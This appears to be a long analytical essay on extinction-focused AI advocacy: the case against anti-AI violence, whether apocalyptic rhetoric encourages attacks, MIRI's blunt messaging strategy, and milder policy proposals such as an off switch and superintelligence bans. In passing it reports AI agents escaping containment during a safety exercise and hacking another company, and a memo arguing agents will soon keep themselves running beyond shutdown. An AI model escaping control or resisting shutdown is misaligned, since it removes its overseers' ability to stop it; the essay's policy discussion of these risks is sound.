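The argument that violence wouldn't work isn't enough as the only reason to reject it, because it leaves each listener to estimate what an attack would achieve. When 8 billion lives are at stake, a tiny mistake in that estimate can reverse the answer. Someone who believes an attack would lower the risk by one in a million will calculate that it saves 8,000 people on average. Nobody could measure so small an effect, and the true effect could just as well be harmful. Like the victim in Pascal's mugging, he would be letting the size of the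 stakes make up for the lack of evidence. A firm rule against violence protects both him and everyone else from his bad estimates.

A harder objection than the utilitarian one is that ordinary morality lets people use force to defend others. One reader of Yudkowsky's post thought reasonable people shouldn't be expected to hold back from acting against those who "seem to be trying to kill everyone". But such force is usually justified only if the attack is imminent, no milder option is available, and the force can stop the attack. An AI executive isn't about to attack anyone, and informed people disagree about whether his work will ever kill anybody. Those who think it will can still use elections, courts and protests. Yudkowsky's practical point that violence wouldn't work is also part of the moral argument, because it concerns the third condition. But violence would fail the first two even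 if he were wrong about its effects.

Philosophers disagree about whether it would be right to kill one person if doing so were certain to save everyone. No real person is in that position, since nobody could know that an attack would save the world.

### Whether the language raises the risk anyway

A speaker can have a consistent case against violence and still make violence more likely, because some listeners will hear only that everyone is going to die, and others won't be thinking clearly. Whether the message has this effect is a question about cause and effect, which the logic of the extinction premise can't settle.

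*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) makes the security case for changing the language. Abrams argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. The Islamic State used a vision of the last days to justify its brutality and give recruits a sense of urgency. White supremacist "accelerationists" commit attacks to hasten the collapse of the present order. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, justified nearly 20 years of bombings by pointing to the disaster he thought industrial technology would bring.

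Abrams's AI cases are Moreno-Gama and the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths. The group's leader, Ziz LaSota, came out of the rationalist community, an online movement in which worry about AI is common, though Abrams says LaSota doesn't represent it. Before the attack on Altman's home, Moreno-Gama had said on a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. Abrams concludes that this mindset led him to the attack.

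These examples make the mechanism plausible, but they can't show how strong it is, because Abrams chose movements that had already become violent. To learn whether apocalyptic belief makes people violent, researchers would have to compare believers, including those who stayed peaceful, with similar people who don't share the belief. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be roughly 100 million adults, almost none of whom have attacked anyone over it.

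The content of the belief probably also matters. Jehovah's Witnesses expect Armageddon and refuse to fight in wars. They leave the end of the world to God, so they have no reason to prevent it or bring it about themselves. The extinction message is different because its advocates say that particular companies are causing the disaster and that people can still stop them. This gives listeners a reason to act, and it gives an unstable listener a target for his anger.

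Even a very small effect on each listener could matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message reaches 50 million people and raises each person's chance of committing an attack from one in 50 million to two in 50 million. The message would then cause one additional attack on average. Nearly every listener would be unaffected, and no survey could detect the difference. A defender who says the message hardly ever makes anyone violent and a critic who says someone got hurt because of it could both be right.

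Moreno-Gama's case doesn't show which of these is closer to the truth. The prosecution's account of his writings makes it likely that fear of extinction shaped his choice of target, but he might have harmed someone even without that fear. His lawyers say he was psychotic, which may mean that he would have fixated on something else, or that he was the kind of listener whom frightening language affects most. Mowshowitz notes that nobody knows how much PauseAI's rhetoric influenced Moreno-Gama and how much he sought out the forum because of what he already believed.

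Other violence and threats around that time had less to do with extinction. A few days before the attack on Altman, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a datacenter, and left a note reading "no data centers". Instagram comments cheering the attack on Altman frightened Mowshowitz most, and they came from members of the public with no apparent interest in extinction. Political violence had become more prominent in the United States over many issues, and he thinks something other than AI must explain that rise.

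Experts who follow the campaign groups disagree about how much the groups are to blame for violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that when people such as Yudkowsky keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised if a young and anxious follower turns to extreme action. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that ask for regulation or a pause. He warns that ignoring their concerns can cause resentment, and says the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

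On that view, a peaceful campaign may prevent attacks by giving frightened people something else to do. PauseAI and one of Stop AI's leaders say so, though both have an interest in believing it. Stop AI's history suggests it doesn't always work. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. He had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence during a dispute with the group and had allegedly assaulted one of its leaders. He was still missing when Goldman wrote in April.

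### Who should lower the temperature

Altman responded to the attack in a blog post, where he called public anxiety about AI justified and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He linked the attack to a critical New Yorker profile of him, which he called "incendiary", a word he later withdrew.

Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* replies that the heads of AI companies had been talking this way for a decade. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, says none of this means Altman deserved to be attacked. He thinks people who can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn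 to violence, and he criticises OpenAI for lobbying against such laws.

Abrams also directs much of her criticism at executives. If alarming language makes violence more likely, warnings from the people building AI probably contribute as much as Yudkowsky's, and they reach a larger audience. The people building AI would then be responsible too, though that would not make anyone else less responsible.

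Some critics describe public alarm about AI as "stochastic terrorism", speech that makes an attack by some unknown listener likely without calling for one. Yudkowsky agrees that the movement's leaders have a duty to ask their followers to stay peaceful, and says they do. But he argues that they can't succeed every time, given how common mental illness is, and that society shouldn't stop discussing a grave danger because a disturbed person might hear. He points out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could already find serious security holes in every operating system and browser, so a ban on alarming talk would suppress warnings about dangers that already exist.

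Yudkowsky is right that the risk of misuse isn't enough reason to stay silent. Doctors have to warn people about epidemics even though some frightened person may attack a stranger he thinks is infected. But a doctor can give the warning without calling a neighbourhood the enemy. Yudkowsky's argument justifies the warning, but it is a much weaker defence of insults and threats that don't inform people about the danger.

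He also blames a few accelerationists (people who want AI to advance as fast as possible), who taunted believers before and after the attack for not being violent. He tells young readers that someone who taunts them into a fight expects to gain from it. People also taunt one another for fun, so the taunts are weak evidence about what violence would achieve, but his advice is good for anyone tempted to respond.

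### What advocates asked one another to stop saying

Mowshowitz thinks almost all prominent people who fear extinction have consistently opposed violence. He asks the exceptions to stop using certain language, even when they believe it is accurate. He asks them not to call people at AI companies "evil" or "murderers", and especially not "mass murderers" or "child murderers", unless those people are legally murderers. After an attack, he asks them not to say "what did you expect", claim that the companies brought it on themselves, or describe violence as the inevitable result of nobody stopping the companies. He also avoids the word "traitor" himself.

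Calling a named executive a murderer makes violence seem more justified than warning that a technology may kill everyone does. The warning describes a danger, and listeners can respond by asking for a law. "Murderer" suggests that the executive is already killing people on purpose, and most people think it right to stop a murderer by force. The word therefore adds the imminence and guilt missing from the argument that violence is justified to defend others. It is also inaccurate because, as far as anyone can tell, the executives don't intend to kill anybody.

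Mowshowitz also asks advocates to accept that people who say they aren't worried about extinction mostly mean it, even if their reasons seem stupid. Accusing someone of lying to please the AI companies requires strong evidence, and shouting the accusation persuades neither the accused nor most onlookers. In return, he asks opponents to accept that people who say they fear extinction really do.

Advocates can do all of this without giving up the extinction message. In the same post, Mowshowitz writes that all humans will probably die. Abrams asks for more. She wants people in the industry to avoid "doomerism" and base their account of AI on "facts and not fear". That rule works for someone who exaggerates, but Yudkowsky would say that the facts themselves are frightening. Mowshowitz's rules are easier to adopt because speakers can follow them whatever probability they give to extinction, and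 can still say everything they need to explain the danger.

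## The case for saying it plainly anyway

Mowshowitz asks advocates to drop a few words, but others have asked MIRI to change much more. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI says its communications manager kept hearing that it should be more diplomatic, stay close to what politicians already find reasonable, and not waste credibility on sounding weird. MIRI declined, saying it had considered the alternatives and thought bluntness had the best chance of working, even if some people stopped inviting its staff to meetings for a while.

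### From belief to law

MIRI wants the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI everywhere. Politicians build coalitions by trading concessions, and MIRI fears that they would weaken a law meant to keep humanity alive until it was useless. Unlike a smaller tax cut, which still gives its supporters something, a partial halt may only delay superintelligence. MIRI concludes that politicians will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that misaligned AI would kill everyone, including their children.

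Critics complain that a ban appeals only to people who accept the extinction premise. MIRI more or less agrees. It hopes first to change the minds of people who think superintelligence would probably be fine, and expects their support for a ban to follow. So doubters' dislike of the ban is no objection to the strategy. A critic needs to show that the message fails to change doubters' minds, or that changing them wouldn't lead to a ban.

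"If and only if" is too strong in both directions. An official who puts the risk at 25 percent, as in the invented example, could have good reason to support a ban without believing that everyone will die. Most states have banned chemical weapons, though nobody expected them to exterminate humanity. A ban on superintelligence would require states to give up something they expect to make them rich, so perhaps only the fear of death would be enough, but that is a guess about politicians. Nor is it enough for some officials to be convinced, since Soares admits that those in Washington who share his concerns can't solve the problem unless far more officials, there and abroad, join them.

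MIRI also gives three reasons for its tone. First, many other groups already practise coalition politics, and MIRI says many of their staff agree with it in private but say something weaker in public, so hardly anyone states the view candidly. Second, it thinks audiences are tired of political theatre and know when somebody is manipulating them. Third, it doubts that a weaker message could motivate measures as drastic as the ones it wants.

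The first reason, dividing up the work, would hold even if the blunt message persuaded fewer people than a mild one, provided it reached some whom the mild one missed. But it assumes that the blunt group doesn't damage the others' reputation, and jacquesthibs feared such damage after the TIME article. The second reason is only partly right. People can often tell when a politician is dodging a question, but bluntness doesn't help them tell a careful expert from a sincere crank.

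MIRI wants to "shatter" the *Overton window*, the range of policies that a politician can propose at a given time without seeming extreme, instead of shifting it. Somebody who wants to shift the window asks for slightly more than people will accept, waits until they get used to it and asks again. MIRI thinks there may be no time for that. (In the meantime it also makes a smaller request, that governments prepare the means to halt AI development later.)

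MIRI's strategy is aimed mainly at policymakers and their staff, then at the advisers they trust, especially those with national security experience. MIRI also wants to reach the public, because elected officials like to please voters, and technical readers, because they will hold it to a high standard. It doesn't expect to convince a large majority of officially recognised AI experts and doesn't think it has to. But MIRI says that some policymakers lack the background to check its claims. Those policymakers are likely to ask what most experts think, which makes this approach risky.

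*Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, by a former English teacher who joined MIRI's communications team, describes the rules the team's writers follow. They try to sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants, and they don't knowingly use a weak argument, even if it is persuasive. They don't demand a halt in the hope of settling for some regulation. They avoid plans that depend on how some people react to other people's reactions, and phrases that might make readers think of party politics.

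He mentions that readers aren't used to writers who follow these rules, so MIRI's staff worry that lively writing will make readers suspect a sales pitch and look for hidden motives. Following the rules keeps the writing honest but doesn't convince readers that it is.

### Why not talk about something else

Some people who fear superintelligence think it wiser to talk in public about job losses, deepfakes, the water that datacenters use or terrorists who get help from a chatbot. Soares gives four reasons against this in the book's online supplement:

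1. It is dishonest, and listeners notice. Arguments about a problem that the speaker considers secondary tend to sound slightly off.
2. It is probably unnecessary, because in his experience officials respond better to frank talk about superintelligence.
3. It doesn't solve the problem. A law that stops deepfakes leaves companies free to build a superintelligence.
4. It is too slow. There may not be years in which to lead people from familiar dangers to the unfamiliar one.

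The third reason is the strongest, and the record so far fits it. Soares has spent years watching acquaintances in policy work warn about chatbot-assisted bioterrorism, and he can't see that this has done anything to prevent superintelligence. But he acknowledges that the issues overlap and that advocates can gain support by pointing out the overlap.

Soares told a longer story in 2025, before the book came out, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. Friends of his had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for tougher rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters concluded that Soares's advice had been wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have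 become law.

Soares concluded the opposite. Senator Ted Cruz was arguing that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance was arguing that it would protect the big technology companies from competition. Soares took this to mean that politicians hadn't understood that anyone was worried about extinction. He thought their suspicion was natural, because people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports.

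Some listeners hear a demand for airstrikes and decide that the premise must be false. If Soares is right, others hear a demand for safety reports and decide that the speaker doesn't believe the premise. But the second problem arises only for advocates who are nearly certain of doom, because someone who puts the risk at 10 percent can sincerely ask for safety reports. Soares tells people to say what they believe, and if Alexander followed that advice, his message would be milder than the extinction message.

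Soares concedes that the story of SB 1047 doesn't settle the argument, because he and his friend could each fit it to what they already thought. The Cruz and Vance quotations don't help much either, because neither man had a vote in the California legislature, and politicians who fully understood the extinction argument could still have worried about China.

### What a slogan, an article and a book can do

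MIRI plans to reach people with two kinds of material. "Wave" content, such as a television interview or a social media post, follows the news and soon disappears. "Rock" content, such as a book or a website, stays useful for years. MIRI hopes that people will hear about the danger on a talk show, look it up, read the longer argument and subscribe to a newsletter that reminds them of it.

This answers part of the objection that the extinction message gives doubters no evidence. "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" contains no argument, but it may only need to make a person curious enough to open the book. The plan fails with people who dismiss the slogan and never look further, and the strategy doesn't show how common they are. MIRI admitted in 2024 that it found it hard to measure how effective its various channels were.

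A slogan can also show that a belief is nothing to be ashamed of, which matters a good deal to Soares. He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker. They treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if an advocate sounds ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if he sounds as though he is describing an ordinary serious threat. A slogan may also show people with private fears that others share them. This helps a campaign by bringing existing believers into the open, but it doesn't create new ones.

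Soares suggests asking a dismissive listener what they know that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers don't. This is a good way to show that the worry isn't fringe, but it doesn't support the slogan, because most of those people speak of a risk rather than a certainty. Soares's own estimate of the risk is above 95 percent, so a listener could also ask what he knows that they don't.

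An article has room for some reasoning and can reach a huge audience in a few days. Yudkowsky recalls in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that he had one day to write his piece for TIME because the magazine wanted it to be topical. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. The piece introduced the subject to people who had never considered it, though it made little case for the premise.

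A book is the only one of these with room for the whole case and replies to objections, so if the strategy changes doubters' beliefs, it probably does so mainly through the book and its supplement. But people who think the title is absurd will seldom choose to read it. MIRI tried to get around this by sending advance copies to people whose opinions other readers might trust.

### The evidence from Washington

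Soares has talked with elected officials since mid-2023 and says that many of the conversations were encouraging. His favourite example is a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing anyone said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The elected official at the table replied that he was much more worried about AI that improves itself until it wipes out humanity, and that this might begin within three years. Soares tells a similar story in the book's supplement, where the guests talk about terrorists and the official's answer is almost the same, but this is probably the same dinner and shouldn't be counted as a second example.

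The story shows that at least one official was more alarmed than the advocates who were being careful with him. It doesn't show that plain speaking persuaded him, because he already held the belief before the dinner. Soares chose which of these dinners to describe, and he can't share all the details. He mentions the suspicion that officials say what they think their supporters want to hear. An official who found the idea ridiculous would probably have been polite too.

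The endorsements are better evidence, because Soares explains how he collected them. He and Yudkowsky wrote to famous strangers such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey, and few answered. Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Nearly everyone to whom the pair had some remote personal connection, such as Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, reacted well, though the table they tried to keep of their attempts "quickly devolved into chaos".

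The best result came from national security professionals. Soares thinks only seven were approached. Five gave strong praise, Shanahan gave his qualified statement, and one didn't have time. That is impressive for a book with such a title, and Soares hadn't expected it. But he doesn't explain how the seven were picked, and even if they had been picked at random from the profession, five out of seven would be compatible with a true rate of praise anywhere from about 29 to 96 percent.

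The endorsements differ in how strongly they support the book's argument. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser on national security, calls the book a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Suzanne Spaulding, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, says only that the issue demands attention. R.P. Eddy, a former director on the National Security Council, intends to keep betting on humanity. None of the six who sent a statement asks for a worldwide ban. Their statements show that serious people will put their names beside the extinction message, which critics might not have predicted. But nobody asked these readers what they thought beforehand, so we can't tell whether the book raised anyone's estimate of the risk. Soares does say that some of the people who praised it had been quite sceptical at first.

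The endorsements also impressed the friend who had helped to draft SB 1047. They were "slightly breaking" the friend's idea of where the Overton window was, the friend told Soares, but courage might not have worked in 2023 even though it worked in 2025.

Soares also points to what politicians have said in public. Cruz, interviewing Elon Musk on his podcast, asked how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity. Some of Soares's friends thought this was a bad sign because Cruz sounded dismissive, but Soares was pleased that Cruz was thinking about the subject at all. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI escaping human control. When asked whether the government could pause if that began to happen, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Soares again thought this was a good sign, and some of his friends disagreed. If a dismissive remark and a worried one both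 count as progress, such remarks are a weak test of the strategy.

In his answer, Vance doubted that a halt would hold in China, but he didn't dispute that AI might get out of control. Telling him again that everyone will die wouldn't resolve his doubt about China.

In 2025, several members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would endorse it in public. By 2026, one senator was saying openly that AI might end humanity.

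### The datacenter bill

Yudkowsky's most specific evidence is his account of a bill to ban new datacenters in the United States until the country had sensible regulations. The people proposing it asked what he thought. He answered that an AI could take an American's job, or a superintelligence could kill an American, just as easily from another country's datacenter. They later added a provision against exporting GPUs to countries without similar rules. He writes that he is still amazed that his words "plausibly had any effect whatsoever".

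He names neither the bill nor its sponsors, but his description closely matches the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced it on 25 March and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. A House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) followed on 24 June, with cosponsors including James McGovern and Rashida Tlaib.

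The Senate bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI datacenters until Congress passed laws to protect the public. Under those laws, the government would have to approve AI products before their release, workers would share in the profits, and new datacenters would have to create union jobs without raising household electricity bills. Section 4 would ban exporting chips and computers for AI datacenters or other large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws.

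If this is the bill Yudkowsky means, he may well have influenced it. But he doesn't give the drafters' own explanation for adding the export rule, and others could have suggested it. ControlAI, for example, also argues that banning datacenters in one country isn't enough. Yudkowsky's remark mentioned jobs as well as death, so a politician who cared only about employment could have found it convincing.

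The sponsors' reasons are just as mixed. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders's office says the export ban is meant to keep countries from racing one another to replace workers on a vast scale or to build "an AI that destroys the planet". The bill opens with ten warnings about AI, mostly from executives. Six are about machines replacing human workers, and only one, Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe people out, mentions extinction.

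The episode weakly supports MIRI's theory of how strong laws get passed. It suggests politicians will listen to the argument that a halt has to be worldwide. But they put that argument into a bill about wages and electricity, the kind of coalition politics MIRI expected to ruin any serious measure. The bill would also leave existing datacenters running, so companies could keep training AI in them.

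Sanders's own language has been blunter than his bill's. When he announced it, he called AI "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. In April he brought American and Chinese scientists together to discuss that threat, as Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports. On 3 September he and the Democratic representative Greg Casar announced a second bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and direct the government to work with other countries to prevent it everywhere. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

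This is the best evidence that a worldwide ban has become something a senator can propose, but it is harder to say who made that possible. Sanders argued that the heads of the AI companies admit they are losing control of their technology, and he cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. Those events might have persuaded him without MIRI's writing, though MIRI may also have prepared him to see what they meant. One senator's example can't settle the question, and it was unclear when he announced the proposal how many colleagues would support him.

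### Choosing what to say first

*Communications in Hard Mode* forbids lies, bad arguments and hidden motives, but it doesn't determine which true statement a speaker should begin with. A commenter on the essay made this point against MIRI, and it is a better objection than the advice to talk about water use.

The commenter would say that alignment might be very difficult, so nobody should build systems smarter than humans without a sound case that they are safe, and that some experts put the danger near 99 percent and others near 1 percent, so nobody knows. The commenter thinks that "if we build it we all die" overstates what people collectively know, reduces the movement's credibility and invites mockery. A MIRI employee could honestly make the milder claims, because MIRI also thinks alignment is difficult and knows that experts disagree.

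Soares's four reasons hardly apply to this proposal. The speaker doesn't pretend to care about something else, and talks about superintelligence from the first sentence. Mentioning that experts disagree doesn't take years, either. Only the claim that people respond better to frank talk is relevant, and Soares's evidence compares frank talk with evasive talk, not with a different kind of frank talk.

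A speaker who makes the extinction claim loses far less credibility with a listener who already finds it fairly likely, as the earlier example about trust showed. So the commenter's approach would help if the speaker began with facts the listener could check, and those facts raised her estimate of the risk before he made the claim.

Another commenter, who works at MIRI but was speaking personally, gave two replies. First, they said the slogan doesn't require alignment to be hard, only that companies on their present course will build a superintelligence before solving it. That is a fair clarification, but experts disagree about this too. Second, they said MIRI has never claimed to speak for the whole field, and other organisations can report the range of expert opinion. This defends MIRI against a charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't show that leaving out the disagreement persuades more people.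 The critic answered that mentioning it would take MIRI hardly any work.

A stronger defence is that the milder opening may persuade people of the wrong thing. Somebody who hears that the experts are divided may ask for more research, and the critic concedes that some people, told they had a 50 percent chance of survival, would say "roll the dice!" MIRI doesn't expect research to succeed in time, so it would consider the listener who asks for more research unpersuaded. Alexander or Bentham's Bulldog would probably count the same conversation as a success. The best opening therefore depends partly on what the speaker wants the listener to do, and a speaker who would accept less than a ban has much less reason to begin with everybody's death.

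MIRI already chooses which of its beliefs to emphasize. It believes that never building smarter-than-human AI would be a tragedy, and its 2024 strategy mentions this in a footnote. Some of its staff care even more about losing everything humanity might have become over millions of years than about the deaths of people now alive. Extinction is easier to explain, and most people would mind it more.

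Critics have argued that a misaligned superintelligence might keep some people alive, because it might care about them slightly and doing so would take perhaps a millionth of its resources. A commenter on *Communications in Hard Mode* who finds this plausible puts the chance that "we all die" at only 25 to 50 percent, even assuming that such a system has taken over completely. One member of MIRI's staff thought survival extremely unlikely, and would not have felt comfortable with MIRI's confident language if survival had seemed even 10 percent likely. If MIRI came to expect that AI would ruin everything but leave people alive, the staff member would want it to change its message, even though the new one would be less forceful.

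If that happened, the ban would still be mostly justified, because permanently losing the world to a machine is a good reason not to build it. But the slogan would be false, and an organisation that has built its reputation on that one sentence, and put it on the cover of a bestseller, would find it painful to withdraw. The staff member deserves credit for noticing this beforehand.

### MIRI's strategy in late 2026

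MIRI still wants an international halt and still says that superintelligence threatens everyone with extinction, but its view of how much people already know has changed. By December 2026 it was saying that the global conversation about AI had begun, citing Coxon's resignation, a series of incidents with rogue AI, and calls from AI executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown. MIRI researcher Aaron Scher wrote in a statement endorsed by Soares and Yudkowsky that the policy world had learned of the danger only recently.

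MIRI now spends more effort responding to events. In the summer it started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) also lists appearances by MIRI's leaders, including one on Fox News in which Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos to introduce broader concerns about advanced AI. In 2024 MIRI said it would leave protests to others, but the book's website has since recruited people for a march.

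Some of the new material addresses objections that the extinction message doesn't. One memo argues that AI agents will soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control, so a company couldn't simply shut them down. Another collects statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures to show that China is willing to cooperate, which responds to Vance's doubt much more directly than describing everyone's death would.

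MIRI refuses to bargain over its position, but it still welcomes smaller steps. In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team called a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to evaluate the risks of advanced AI "an exciting step". MIRI's writers also vary their wording. In May 2026 MIRI (2026) introduced a piece on an international agreement by saying that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". That is much milder than the sentence in the book and easier for a doubter to consider. MIRI was still publishing its 90 percent figure in July, so the milder wording didn't reflect a change of mind.

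## Messages that need less agreement

When MIRI softens its wording, it asks doubters to believe less but still calls for the same worldwide halt. Other campaigners have changed what they ask for as well as how they word it. These requests differ in what a listener must already believe for them to make sense. A worldwide ban makes sense to someone who thinks the risk of extinction is substantial, though not necessarily near 90 percent, and who expects the ban to work. Several other requests make sense to people who hold neither belief.

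| Message | What a listener must believe | Request | Main backers | What had followed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement, 2023 | AI might cause extinction, and people can reduce the risk | Make reducing it a global priority | Heads of leading AI companies, prominent researchers | OpenAI lobbied against several AI laws |
| Future of Life Institute statement, October 2025 | Nobody has shown that superintelligence would be safe, or the public hasn't agreed to it | Prohibit it until both have changed | 71,390 signers by July 2026 | No ban, but a bill in Congress for a permanent one |
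| MIRI's off switch, 2024 | Governments may one day want to halt AI development | Prepare the means now | MIRI | A much narrower US bill, still in committee |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | The world may need to buy time | US support for tools that could slow AI everywhere | 1,224 employees of AI companies | A draft bill that would let a regulator limit the pace |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Safety work is falling behind, and a year or two would help | Outside evaluators, then a coordinated slowdown | Altman, Musk, Hassabis | Evaluators began work, but Trump rejected a slowdown |
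| Campaigns on jobs, electricity and other nearer harms | AI is hurting people now or soon will | Limits on datacenters, protection for workers | Politicians in both parties | Voters passed more than 40 measures restricting datacenters |

### The statements of 2023 and 2025

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety published the shortest of these messages in 2023. Its signers agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People can sign it whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 95 percent.

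The Center's sentence specifies no law, limit or deadline, which helps to explain why Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it. Earlier that year the Future of Life Institute had asked for a six-month pause, and according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Musk was the only leader of an AI company to support that request.

OpenAI's later conduct shows how little a signature committed anyone to. Platformer reports that the company lobbied against SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed, and lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It also reports that OpenAI sent a sheriff with a subpoena to the home of a man who was campaigning for another California bill, and backed an Illinois bill that would protect AI companies from liability for serious harm, provided they published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.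 None of this strictly contradicts the sentence Altman signed, since a company can think a risk is a priority and a particular bill is bad. The trouble with a sentence so easy to accept is that nobody can say he broke his word.

The Future of Life Institute asked for much more in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

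These conditions put the burden of proof on those who say superintelligence would be safe. MIRI has to persuade a listener that superintelligence would kill everyone, whereas a signer of this statement only has to think that nobody has shown it would be safe. Both conditions must hold, so someone who expects scientists to solve alignment can still sign if she thinks the public should decide whether to live alongside machines smarter than people. The statement's introduction lists extinction last, after concerns such as economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity.

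Prince Harry, Hinton and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures and called the signers a bipartisan coalition. But no leader of an AI company had signed by the end of that October. The companies' leaders had accepted the earlier statement about extinction, which restricted nothing, but this one would stop a project several of them were openly pursuing. That restriction is the obvious explanation for their absence, though their views or finances may have changed between 2023 and 2025.

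Signing the statement requires less belief about the danger than supporting MIRI's position does, but the prohibition could delay any cures from superintelligence for as long as MIRI's ban would. The signers also don't specify who would measure the consensus, how much public support counts as strong, or what governments should do about a country that ignores the prohibition. Anyone who tries to turn the statement into a treaty will have to consider airstrikes, even though people who recoil from them can sign without doing so.

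Sanders and Casar released the details of their bill to ban superintelligence on 23 September 2026. The ban would be permanent, which makes it stricter than the statement in that respect. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department wrote safety rules, and some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years.

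Two supporters of the ban give quite different reasons. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should be playing such games. Only Scholz comes close to the extinction premise, so the ban can attract people who would not accept the book's title.

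They have little chance of getting it soon. Trump opposes broad federal oversight of AI. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Even if every Democrat supported the bill, they would fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

### Preparing to stop without deciding to

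MIRI's own smaller request is the *off switch*, which its 2024 strategy defines as international controls on computing power sufficient to halt dangerous AI development, together with quick procedures for using them. A listener who doesn't expect a catastrophe can still support this if they believe governments might one day want to stop.

A doubter can have good reason to want an off switch even if she should oppose a ban today. Suppose she sees a 10 percent chance that evidence will soon show the risk of extinction to be 50 percent, and a 90 percent chance that it will show there is no risk. Her overall estimate is then 5 percent. The imaginary ban from earlier halves the risk to 8 billion people but causes 440 million deaths on average, counting those from lost medicine. If governments imposed it today, she would expect it to save 200 million lives and cause 440 million deaths. With an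 off switch, they could wait and impose it only if the evidence showed a 50 percent risk. The ban would then save 2 billion lives and cause 440 million deaths, a net gain of 1.56 billion lives. A 10 percent chance of that gain is worth 156 million lives on average, so the off switch would be worth preparing unless the preparations did extreme harm.

This works only if the evidence arrives while a halt is still possible. If it would arrive in time in only one case in ten, the value of the off switch falls to about 16 million lives. MIRI doubts that there will be a clear warning at all, so it treats the off switch as an addition to its demand for a ban rather than a replacement.

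Anthropic made a similar request in June 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the company wanted governments and AI developers to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" their work. Anthropic loosely modeled the idea on the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, and thought the leading companies would have to take part and be able to prove they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, says in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he doesn't think it is "a genuine call to slow down".

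He may be wrong about Anthropic's motives, but an option places no burden on a company until someone builds the means to carry it out. People can favour preparation for years while very little of it gets done.

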